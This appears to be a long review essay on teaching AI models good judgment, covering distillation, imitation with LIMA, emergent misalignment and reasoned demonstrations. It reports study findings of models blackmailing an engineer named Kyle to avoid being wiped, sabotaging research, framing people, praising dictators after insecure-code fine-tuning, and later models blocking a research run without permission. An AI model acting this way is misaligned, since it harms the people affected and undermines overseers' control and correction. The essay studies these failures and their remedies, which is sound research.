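If the student gives "tonight" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. The student gets feedback on every token, in situations of its own making, and the teacher doesn't have to write anything. One weakness, which Song and Zheng point out in their survey, is that a low score does not indicate what the student should write instead. The update raises the probability of each other token in proportion to the probability the student already gives it, so a token with a probability near zero gains almost nothing.

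Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, work out the size of this effect. If the student gives a token probability $p$ and then writes it, one small update changes that probability by an amount proportional to $|A_t|\,p(1-p)^2$, give or take a factor of two, where $A_t$ is the token's score. Suppose the right continuation of a bad draft starts with "Actually", and the student gives that word one chance in 10,000. The student would rarely write the word, and when it did, even an excellent score would barely raise the word's probability.

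In their experiments, a student whose predictions already overlapped with the teacher's learned well. Another student of the same teacher, with less overlap, ended up further from the teacher in some situations than it had started. Training can also produce what Zhang and colleagues call spurious agreement, where the student repeats itself at great length and the teacher's predictions match its own at each step. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand gave the student a better start, so this kind of correction seems to work best on a learner that can already produce something like the teacher's outputs.

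A weaker student may need to see the correction carried out. In *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the student begin an attempt and the teacher continue it for a while, then trained the student on the continuation. In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, the untrained student succeeded 0.12% of the time. Training on token scores lowered this to 0%, while training on continuations raised it to 7.5%. The teacher succeeded 15.6% of the time. Continuations did not beat every competing method in every task, but they require only the teacher's text, so the counselor can provide them by writing the next few sentences of a letter, without having to state the probability of each word.

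### A good teacher that gives bad scores

In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, Zhao and Yu (2026) tested whether on-policy distillation fails because the student's errors compound until it reaches situations that the teacher can't handle either. They found the turns where an untrained student differed most from its teacher and let the teacher take over from there. The teacher did better than the student in all three environments: 44.2% against 39.9% in a set of household tasks, 10.2% against 6.1% in a shopping task, and 27.5% against 18.6% in ScienceWorld. Yet students trained on the same teacher's scores kept running out of turns.

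Zhao and Yu attribute this to the teacher scoring each word without seeing how the attempt ends. Another look around the room is reasonable on its own, so the teacher doesn't mark it down, and the student can keep looking until it runs out of turns. When they showed the teacher one of its own successful continuations, the probability it gave to the student's hedging and searching words fell about two to three times as much as the probability it gave to the rest of the student's thinking. They then trained a copy of the teacher to give these better-informed scores without seeing a continuation. Students trained with this copy beat the best of three recent competing methods in all twelve combinations of model and environment, by 12.8 points on average, though each result comes from a single training run.

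The takeovers do not rule out compounding errors, because the teacher failed more often than not from the student's situations, and nine times out of ten in the shopping task. But the gap between acting well and scoring well is plausible in advice too. If the man asks whether to warn his sister, it is sensible to say that family matters are delicate, that he should choose his moment, and that he might first find out how bad the flooding is. A counselor who marked these sentences one by one could approve of them all. The reply might still omit the advice to warn her, and she could sign the contract while he waited.

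### Mistakes that pass from teacher to student

A student may also learn its teacher's faults. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, gave teachers a harmless, easily counted fault, ending a list one item early in about 20% of cases. The students almost never did this on their own. When they learned from the choices the teacher would have made at each point in their own text, their rate of early endings rose by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps. When the teacher only scored what the students wrote, as on-policy distillation commonly does, the rate rose by less than 0.05 points.

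The difference comes from the factor that makes rare words hard to learn. Let $q$ be the teacher's probability of making the error and $p$ the student's. In a simplified model with two options, learning from the teacher's choices moves the student's log-odds of the error at a speed proportional to $q-p$, while learning from scores moves them in proportion to

$$p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

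With $q=0.2$ and $p=0.0007$, the first is about fifty times as fast. Scoring thus protects a student from a teacher's bad habits for the same reason that it fails to teach good habits the student lacks. Having the counselor write the next sentence would teach the assistant to retract bad advice, but it would also teach the assistant any blind spot she has.

The protection is only partial. In runs five times as long, three of eight students in one model family acquired the error at the teacher's full rate. Students in that family that already made the error in as few as 0.11% of their outputs moved at least halfway to the teacher's rate within the original 42 steps. The error also did not appear in this family when testers checked only each model's single most likely output, so a developer would have to examine several sampled replies to the same letter.

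### Correction by reward

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to correct a model's own attempts, without asking an expert what to do. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning on tasks whose rules changed between training and test. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In both this game and a navigation task, reinforcement learning improved performance under the changed rules, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it. But the reinforcement learning came after an initial round of fine-tuning, which the model needed to follow the required format.

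Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that much of the failure came from using the same instructions in every example. If a king always counts as 10 in training, a model can ignore the sentence stating that rule and still answer correctly. When they varied the instructions, supervised models followed new rules much better. Adding worked reasoning also helped with harder problems, and the two changes together matched or beat reinforcement learning. As with causal confusion, the remedy was to add examples that separate the cues. The result weakens the general claim in Chu and colleagues' title, but not their finding that narrow demonstrations generalize badly.

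The coding study by Li and colleagues is also evidence against a simple ranking. Reinforcement learning improved their students by only about half a point, far less than cloning did, but it used 293 tasks where the other methods used 2,338, so the comparison is not fair. The study is more useful for separating who produces the situations from whether the feedback depends on the outcome, which Chu and colleagues changed together. DAgger's targets come from the teacher, as cloning's do, but many of its situations come from the student, and it beat cloning by 4.4 and 6.4 points. At least part of the benefit that people credit to rewards may therefore come from practice in situations the learner produces.

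Rewards have one clear advantage over token scores, since they give no credit to an attempt that never finishes. The assistant that kept telling the man to choose his moment would get nothing for its sensible sentences. But it is hard to decide what should get credit. A program can check a sum or a software repair, but not whether the woman was right to keep quiet about the portrait. Her satisfaction a week later is weak evidence, and her brother-in-law's is weaker, since he doesn't know what she thinks. A reward for outcomes would also treat the man who warns his sister out of honesty the same as the man who lets it slip while complaining about the road.

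### What this would take in ethics

None of these experiments trains or tests moral judgment, so better bug-fixing isn't evidence that the same procedure would improve moral advice. Little published work seems to apply DAgger or its descendants to values or character. Reinforcement learning from human feedback corrects a model on its own replies, but usually by scoring the whole reply, which doesn't show how a good adviser would recover from a bad start. The rewritten answers in Kutasov and colleagues' ethical-advice data come closer, but each replaces its draft, whereas DAgger would teach the model to continue from the draft.

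An experiment in ethics would need an expert who stays available throughout training and can judge situations that she would not have got into herself. The counselor is good at answering fresh letters but may be worse at rescuing a conversation in which the assistant has spent twenty turns telling a man that a little water is harmless. Song and Zheng note that even capable teacher models can mislead after a student's error. Replacing her with a stronger language model would remove the demand on her time, but the assistant's judgment would then depend on that model's, including any faults that nobody has noticed.

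The experts would also have to agree reasonably well. Suppose two counselors share the work at random and give opposite verdicts on 20% of letters. Whichever verdict the assistant gives on those letters, it will contradict the counselor on duty half the time, so its measured error rate cannot fall below 10%, even with perfect learning. Over 20 such decisions, the guarantee would allow an extra cost of $2u$ plus the constant, and more rounds would not lower it. Using only one counselor removes the contradiction from the data but doesn't show that she is right. One could instead ask both for their reasons, or leave out the disputed letters, though the assistant may need the most help with those.

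Finally, DAgger requires the learner to make mistakes. When the kart fell off the track, the game put it back in the middle, but nobody can return the sister to the day before she signed the contract. A developer can have the counselor check each draft before it goes out, which protects the correspondents but also prevents the later situations that bad advice would have caused. The assistant would learn to cut a sentence from a draft, but not what to say to a woman who has already confessed and whose brother-in-law has stopped speaking to her. To learn that, it would have to practice on invented correspondents whose reactions were realistic enough for the lesson to carry over to real ones.

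## The case that demonstrations are enough

Defenders of imitation argue that a model doesn't have to learn judgment from the demonstrations, so a thousand replies of 300 tokens each can be enough, even though two or three novels' worth of text seems too little to teach anyone judgment. In pretraining, the model learned to predict text by many kinds of author, including careful advisers, flatterers and swindlers, and predicting a careful adviser well requires a fair idea of what such a person would say. The demonstrations only have to indicate which kind of author to write as, much as Zagzebski's beginner points to an admirable aunt and means a person like *that*.

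A small calculation shows why this could take so few examples. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the authors a model can imitate advises by the counselor's rule, and that each of her replies is four times as likely to come from such an author as from any other. After $n$ replies, the odds that the author is of her kind are

$$\frac{1}{999}\times 4^{\,n}$$

Five replies make the odds about even, and ten raise them to about 1,050 to 1. A network that had never read anything about harm would need far more than ten letters to work out the rule. Fine-tuning does not literally compute these odds, and the calculation assumes that the right author is among the candidates. The candidates must also answer some of the letters differently. If guilt and harm coincide in every letter, the odds rise just as quickly for an author whose replies depend on guilt.

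### LIMA's thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test it, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from question-and-answer forums, a how-to site and a creative-writing forum, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves.

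On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged LIMA's response equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Bard's in 58%. Those rankings are now out of date because they used the April 2023 versions of GPT-4 and Bard. LIMA, which trained on 1,000 examples, also beat a version of the same base model trained on 52,000, and that comparison still matters. In tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers improved the results, but up to sixteen times as many examples of the same kind did not. LIMA's responses also improved during training while its loss on held-out examples got worse, so the researchers had to choose the final version by reading its answers.

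LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and in ten live conversations the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. They infer that the model already had the ability to converse before those conversations were added.

LIMA was less consistent on moral questions. Only 13 of its training examples showed how to decline a harmful request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When someone asked how to get a colleague to leave his girlfriend, LIMA answered that it is unethical to try to break up a happy couple. When someone else wanted to slip a sedative into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, LIMA recommended a drug. Zhou and colleagues observe that it did worse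 when the bad intent was implicit. That is a serious weakness in an adviser, since few letter writers state their bad intentions openly.

### How little information it takes

For some time nobody could test the hypothesis properly because nobody had defined "superficial". In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) defined superficial knowledge as knowledge that can be reproduced by shallow changes to the last step, where the model selects a token. They found that such changes accounted for much of alignment, especially in safety and in avoiding toxic language, but were "not the whole story".

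Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure instead how much information one must add to a model to get a given performance. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

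The program $P$ may contain compressed training examples, a small set of extra weights, or just a prompt. The hypothesis is that for many hard tasks, a short program is enough once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper bound on it.

On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, OLMo3-32B, to 72.2%. With the smaller OLMo3-7B, Vergara-Browne and colleagues reached at most 67.6% using the pretrained network and 1.1% using a randomly initialized one. A 545-byte program cannot contain everything needed to solve these problems, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining.

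The counselor's rule is shorter still. "Advise disclosure exactly when not knowing will harm someone" has 60 characters, or 480 bits at eight bits each. It is useful only to a reader who already knows what counts as harm, such as that a flooded cellar does and an unloved portrait doesn't. A short program can also be misleading, because a list of her 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts takes only 1,000 bits but doesn't help with the next letter. The measure therefore has to use new cases.

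Critics had objected that a few examples rarely bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this, which is why their definition includes the required score. A program the size of one image file raised OLMo3-32B's score on GSM8K to 78.4%, and much longer programs did not improve substantially on that. How much information is enough therefore depends on how good the model has to be. An accuracy of 72% is impressive in arithmetic, where guessing gets almost nothing right, but less so in advice with two possible verdicts, where guessing is right half the time.

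The location of the changes that fine-tuning makes in a network is weaker evidence. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning left a model's internal representations nearly unchanged until the last layers, as one might expect if it affected only style. But training only the middle layers gave 37.5% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 28% for the standard method that trains all layers.

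### Eliciting an ability and creating one

It is tempting to say that demonstrations bring out old abilities and reinforcement learning creates new ones. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that this confuses the training method with its effect. As long as the trained model stays close to the original, both methods can be described by one formula:

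$$q(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_0(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{E(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the base model's probability for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q$ is the probability after training. $E$ is low for responses that the demonstrations or rewards favor, $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the base model is 1,000 times as likely to tell the man to say nothing about the flooding as to tell him to warn his sister. With $\beta = 1$, telling him to warn her becomes the more likely reply once its $E$ is lower than the other reply's by more than $\ln 1000$, about 6.9. A slightly larger difference makes it the usual reply. The assistant then seems to have suddenly acquired a conscience, although training has only reweighted two replies it could already give.

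Reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so Li and Liu use a practical standard they call accessible support, meaning the behaviors a model can produce within a realistic number of attempts. Training that makes such behaviors more reliable is capability elicitation, and training that brings new behaviors within reach is capability creation. Sampling the base model repeatedly can show whether a behavior is already within reach. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, 500 attempts have an over 99% chance of producing at least one solution. But if a solution needs ten steps in a row, each with a one in ten chance, it will turn up on average once in ten billion attempts. To reach it, the developer has to add something like search, tools, or an expert's record of the steps.

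Demonstrations can therefore create an ability if they contain what the model would practically never have written by itself. Li and Liu offer an argument but no experiments, and what counts as out of reach depends on the number of attempts allowed, since a model that fails in 500 attempts may succeed in a million. Their test is still better than inferring the source of an ability from the name of the training method.

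### Insecure code and bad character

An experiment with bad examples provides the best evidence that a model learns more from examples than their surface features. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw nobody had asked for. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that models trained this way praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about matters unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of answers to 48 preregistered questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting, so 6% is the fairer figure.

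Betley and colleagues included two controls, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also describe. Training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security course. The insecure code was nearly the same with or without the legitimate request, so the code alone cannot explain the effect.

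The idea of selecting an author can explain it. Suppose an untrustworthy programmer answers an ordinary request with flawed code half the time, and a careful one does so 1% of the time. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds that the programmer is untrustworthy by 50. If a teacher asks for flawed code to show to a class, both programmers will supply it, so the answer doesn't change the odds.

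Later work has supported and narrowed the finding. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every such data set made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers also found an internal feature that they associate with a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehavior in the fine-tuned models.

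Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It also tended to appear late. One model had learned 93% of the coding task by the eighth of 40 training steps, and its answers to other questions deteriorated only after that. Stopping at the eighth step would therefore have given a developer most of the coding skill without the change in character.

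The term "character" may also overstate how broadly the model changes. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that the misbehavior weakened as questions became less similar to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Rewriting the same content from advice into code, or the reverse, cut the effect by about half. Models prompted to act evil showed no such trend, so Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to a new persona.

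Nadaf nevertheless found a structure resembling a persona in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking that structure during training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also kept the model from learning the bad advice. In the same model, training on insecure code produced no more misaligned answers than training on the educational version. So Betley and colleagues' control result, which the authorship explanation largely depends on, did not replicate in at least one smaller model. The two accounts may be compatible if training strengthens an existing tendency mainly for questions like those in the training data.

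### Whether good examples spread as widely

If training on bad code can make a model worse in general, training on good letters might improve it just as broadly. Wang and colleagues provide some support for this, since they found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. But these examples restored a character that GPT-4o had before. Their result with correct advice is also inconclusive, because a model that already behaves well has little room to improve on a test for malice.

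There is also reason to expect good conduct to be weaker evidence about character than bad conduct, because people with other motives behave well too, as Aristotle's three tellers of the truth illustrate. Suppose a good adviser answers 99% of ordinary letters correctly, and an opportunist who wants to be liked answers 90% correctly. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the adviser is good by only 1.1, while each wrong answer divides them by ten, so it takes about 24 right answers to offset one wrong one.

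On this reasoning, the most useful demonstrations are those in which an opportunist would have acted differently. The counselor might tell a generous client what he doesn't want to hear, or write to admit that last month's advice was wrong. Such letters are presumably rare in any collection, and a developer who selects for pleasant replies may throw them out.

### Imitators that won over their raters

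*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) is the classic warning against relying on demonstrations. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned weaker open models on ChatGPT's outputs. The resulting models matched ChatGPT's style and impressed human raters, but they did not close the gap with ChatGPT on tests of ability. This weakens the evidence from LIMA's human ratings, since those raters may also have rewarded style. It is less of a problem for the GSM8K results, where an answer is either right or wrong.

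Imitation has since done much better in some areas. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite *LIMO* (Ye and colleagues, 2025), which extended the few-examples approach to reasoning. DeepSeek reported in the same year that smaller models became much better at mathematics after supervised training on reasoning written by its R1 model. In the coding study that compared cloning with DAgger, cloning alone roughly tripled the larger student's score.

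These results don't conflict if the effect of demonstrations depends on whether the model had the ability before fine-tuning, as it seems to. If the base model could already solve the problems occasionally, a few good solutions could make it solve them regularly. But a model that lacked the knowledge behind ChatGPT's answers could learn little more than their style. Worked reasoning complicates this because it shows intermediate steps that a bare answer leaves out, which may help the model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

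*Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the same issue one example at a time. After training had converged, the researchers turned each training example into a multiple-choice question and put it to the model repeatedly. On average, 15.3% of the examples remained unlearned, meaning that the model chose the right option in fewer than a fifth of its attempts. The paper identifies five causes, including missing background knowledge and conflicts between the examples and what the model had previously learned. If the same share applied to the counselor's letters, the model would fail to learn about 150 of them.

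This explanation can easily become circular, because one can always credit success to an ability the model already had and blame failure on its absence. To avoid this, researchers have to test the base model first. Xue and colleagues checked whether it answered correctly more than 80% of the time without any examples.

### Was moral judgment there beforehand?

Repeated sampling works as a test in mathematics because a lucky guess is unlikely. It works badly for the counselor's verdicts, since a model choosing "tell" or "leave" at random will be right at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. A better test would use pairs of letters that differ only in the fact that matters. For example, the brother-in-law paints as a hobby in one letter and is about to quit his job to paint in the other. A researcher could give the base model the start of a thoughtful adviser's reply, without stating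 the counselor's rule, and measure how the probability of "tell" changes between the two letters. If it rises reliably across hundreds of pairs, the model already responds to harm.

Another test would check whether the model improves on a subject the letters don't cover. All of the counselor's letters concern awkward truths. If ten of them also improved the model's advice about borrowed money, and ten letters in her style with random verdicts did not, the model must have learned what it needed for that advice in pretraining. If the advice improved only after she supplied hundreds of letters about money as well, that would suggest the model was learning the subject from her.

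Emergent misalignment is indirect evidence that the base model has some moral knowledge. If a model fine-tuned on bad car advice goes on to suggest robbing a bank, it must in some sense represent what the two have in common. But robbing a bank is a stock example of wrongdoing, and a model could recognize it with a very coarse idea of right and wrong. Deciding whether to keep quiet about a portrait takes finer distinctions, and LIMA's failure with the neighbor's dog shows that a model can miss much more obvious ones.

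### Selecting a character and keeping it

Even if ten letters are enough to select the right adviser, later examples may undo that selection. In the calculation at the start of this section, ten more examples that favored other authors equally strongly would return the odds to where they began. Similarly, training on a few thousand flawed programs made GPT-4o behave worse, and training on a few hundred harmless examples corrected it. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more when trained on insecure code, though this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

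Repair may also leave the selected tendency in place. Nadaf tried three ways of editing a fine-tuned model's weights to remove its misaligned tendency, and none removed it. Training a model to have a good character could likewise leave its old characters in place, and the model may revert to habits from pretraining in situations that its examples didn't cover. Aristotle required a just person to act from a firm and unchangeable character, and a high score straight after fine-tuning is not evidence that a model has one.

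A more demanding test would train the model further on something else and then repeat the same questions. Suppose the company later teaches the counselor's assistant to write sales replies, using 6,000 examples that each leave out some awkward fact about a product. None of them mentions a family or a house, but like a reply to the man's letter about his sister, they all advise someone who is about to buy something.

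## The case that demonstrations must carry their reasons

If the counselor writes only "Tell your sister", her reply fits rules about harm, guilt and houses equally well. If she adds "because she would be putting her savings into a cellar that floods", it fits the rule about harm best, since an adviser following the rule about guilt would have no particular reason to mention the savings. Kutasov and colleagues hold that demonstrations of good conduct teach much more when they include such reasons. Their main evidence comes from a test in which a language model can use blackmail to achieve its goal.

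### Scenarios with no honest way out

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* introduced the agentic misalignment evaluation, a set of fictional scenarios, in 2025. In the best-known one, the model handles e-mail for a company and is instructed to pursue a goal, such as serving American interests. It learns from the messages that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair, which it can threaten to expose. Other scenarios give the model a chance to leak company secrets, sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or put an employee in danger. The misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model takes the harmful option.

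The designers deliberately left the model no other way to reach its goal, and Anthropic notes that models preferred ethical ways when they had them. The 22% rate therefore measures how often the model resorted to blackmail when it would otherwise have failed, not how often agents blackmail people in ordinary use.

The models that chose blackmail sometimes noted the ethical problem. In one sample, the model wrote that its plan was an ethical gray area and could count as blackmail, but decided that its goal mattered more. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for such behavior in the Claude 4 models. The rewards used in safety training might have accidentally encouraged it, training for other skills might have caused it as a side effect, or safety training might not have extended to cases like this. They settled on the third because nearly all of the safety training had consisted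 of chats in which the model had no tools.

### Ten thousand refusals

Kutasov and colleagues first tried showing the model the right conduct. They generated scenarios built like the test, in which an assistant with a strong goal comes across an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant did not use the unethical method, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The misalignment rate, averaged over blackmail, research sabotage and framing, fell only from 22% to 15%, even though the training examples closely resembled the test.

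They then added instructions to the prompt while generating the responses. The most effective version asked the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the decision to humans. Before training, they deleted these instructions so the model would learn to respond this way without being asked. The misalignment rate fell to about 3%. Results were similar when the researchers cut every data set to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. With about 85 million tokens of such data, the rate was about 1%.

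Two published excerpts illustrate the contrast. In the first, generated without extra instructions, an assistant that assesses damaged boats could sabotage a competing system whose hasty inspections miss faults. It declines because sabotage would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks. In the second, an assistant could falsify performance data to do better in an unfair comparison. It observes that this would be deception, agrees that the comparison is unfair, and plans to object through proper channels. The first response also gives a reason, though a brief one. The second response is better, and it differs in conduct as well as argument because it shows what an agent with a fair complaint can do instead of cheating.

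### Advice on someone else's dilemma

Training a model on scenarios that closely resemble a test can improve its score more than its general behavior. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

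They therefore looked for data unlike the test, and their ethical-advice set worked best. In these examples, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as the 85 million tokens of near-copies. The resulting model also did better than the models trained on near-copies on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior.

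In one randomly chosen example, a user designs cybersecurity for a power grid. Staff must approve any automatic defense that might affect more than 10% of network capacity, but attacks now move faster than the approvals. The user asks how far to raise the threshold. The assistant declines to name a figure because that decision belongs to the operations teams and leadership, and perhaps to regulators. It asks why an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, suggests acting instantly only where the effects are small and reversible, and asks whether the approval procedure is the real source of delay. The reply contains hardly any explicit ethics. The reasons it gives are mostly facts that would change the answer, which are also what a new correspondent would most need from the counselor.

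A Claude model produced the data in six steps. It divided the constitution into sections, invented scenarios, drafted prompts, improved them, answered them under an instruction to follow the constitution, and rewrote each answer with the relevant section in view. When the researchers skipped improving the prompts, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full procedure. Skipping the final rewrite instead left the rate at 19%, close to the original 22%. Training on the same kind of dilemma with merely decent answers therefore barely changed how the model behaved in the test.

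After training on the advice data, a model facing Kyle's plan considered five options. It rejected the threat as manipulation for its own preservation. It also rejected telling Kyle's superiors about the affair, which had no legitimate connection to the technical decision. It noted that the chief executive had endorsed the wipe, and complied. The model had applied to itself the kind of judgment that its training examples applied to users, and had checked a relevant fact, the executive's approval. Running the scenario again without that approval would show how much it mattered, because a model that had only learned to give in would still comply.

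Later Claude models, whose training used these methods, do not always give in. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated laboratory where several of these models blocked or altered a research run they objected to. They did so without permission, but they told the team. The scenario came from a deliberate search for failures, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. The case still shows that a model with its own reasons may act on them when its developer would prefer that it only state them.

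### What the model falls back on

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the original failures were reversions to pretraining, in which the model met a situation its safety training didn't cover and behaved as its pretraining text would lead one to expect. The story of Kyle reads like the opening of a thriller, and science fiction is full of machines that fight back. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if safety training had improved only the Claude character, though the rate was still high with the name Claude. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites separate evidence, from Ji and colleagues, that language models resist further training and return to tendencies from pretraining.

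On this explanation, developers could also change what the model falls back on. Kutasov and colleagues generated blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about Claude's constitution, as well as stories about AIs that behave well. They trained a base model on these before giving it ordinary chat data, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. (This is the rate for blackmail alone, in a different experiment, so it is not comparable with the 22% above.)

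None of the stories targeted blackmail. Many showed ordinary difficult conversations in which the AI stays calm or sets a boundary while a narrator describes what the AI is thinking. Kutasov and colleagues chose fiction partly because a narrator can give the reasons for an act. They don't know whether including the reasons mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

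A model could also learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. The experimental models that remembered the document better also tended to blackmail less, which Kutasov and colleagues take as a sign that the models were internalizing the content. But training on more documents could improve both scores without one causing the other. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Burnyeat's girl could likewise have reported her father's view that sharing is just without yet having learned it for herself.

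### Two lessons from the same cheese

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how reasons can settle what examples leave open. A model spec is a document that sets out how a model should behave, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers, from Anthropic and its fellows program, midtrained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that explained why an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, in which an assistant expressed those cheese preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on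 economic and cultural questions.

The reasoning about authors from the previous section shows why this can happen. Let $A$ be the rule of preferring what is affordable, $B$ the rule of preferring what is American, and $D$ the demonstrations. After training, the odds between the two rules are

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}$$

Both rules predict the cheese preferences equally well, so the last factor is 1, and adding more cheeses of the same kind keeps it at 1. Fine-tuning on these preferences therefore leaves the odds unchanged, although the documents can shift them beforehand. Including a reason in a demonstration changes the last factor, because a lover of affordable things is much more likely than a patriot to say "I prefer cream cheese because anyone can buy it." The counselor has the same problem with guilt and harm, and she could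 address it by describing her principle beforehand or giving her reasons in each reply.

Reasons also strengthen the training signal. A bare verdict hardly affects the loss, as the earlier 300-token example showed. If the counselor explains the verdict, the model must also predict the words that describe the harm, and it can't do that reliably without working out who could be hurt.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. Their spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means, and it drew on Buddhist thought about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges in a chat, while the test required a model to act as an e-mail agent. Baines, Bostock and colleagues later re-measured the models that Li and colleagues had released, in *Stress-testing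 Alignment Midtraining* (2026). The table gives misalignment rates in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Re-measured | Qwen3-32B | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

The documents have a large effect on the first model and a small one on the second, where the re-measured difference is only three points. Li and colleagues also found that, on both models, training on the documents and then fine-tuning without written reasoning worked better than fine-tuning with written reasoning but no documents. Demonstrations therefore don't need to contain the reasons if the model's other training text does.

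### Whether the reasons did the work

Kutasov and colleagues' final rewrite changed whole answers. It may have added better reasons, but it may also have corrected bad advice, removed evasions or made the answers more consistent with each other. The first drafts probably contained reasons too, since the model was told to follow the constitution when writing them. The jump to 19% shows that the rewrite mattered, but not which part of it. A cleaner experiment would keep the rewritten advice and delete only the sentences that explain it, or replace them with remarks of the same length.

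Li and colleagues come closest to such a control. They compared three specs with the same five rules. One gave the rules alone, another explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many smaller rules to match the second's length. Both additions lowered misalignment, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, this fault fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. On Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with extra rules. Explaining the reasons has a real advantage, but part of the benefit evidently comes from saying more about what the rules require.

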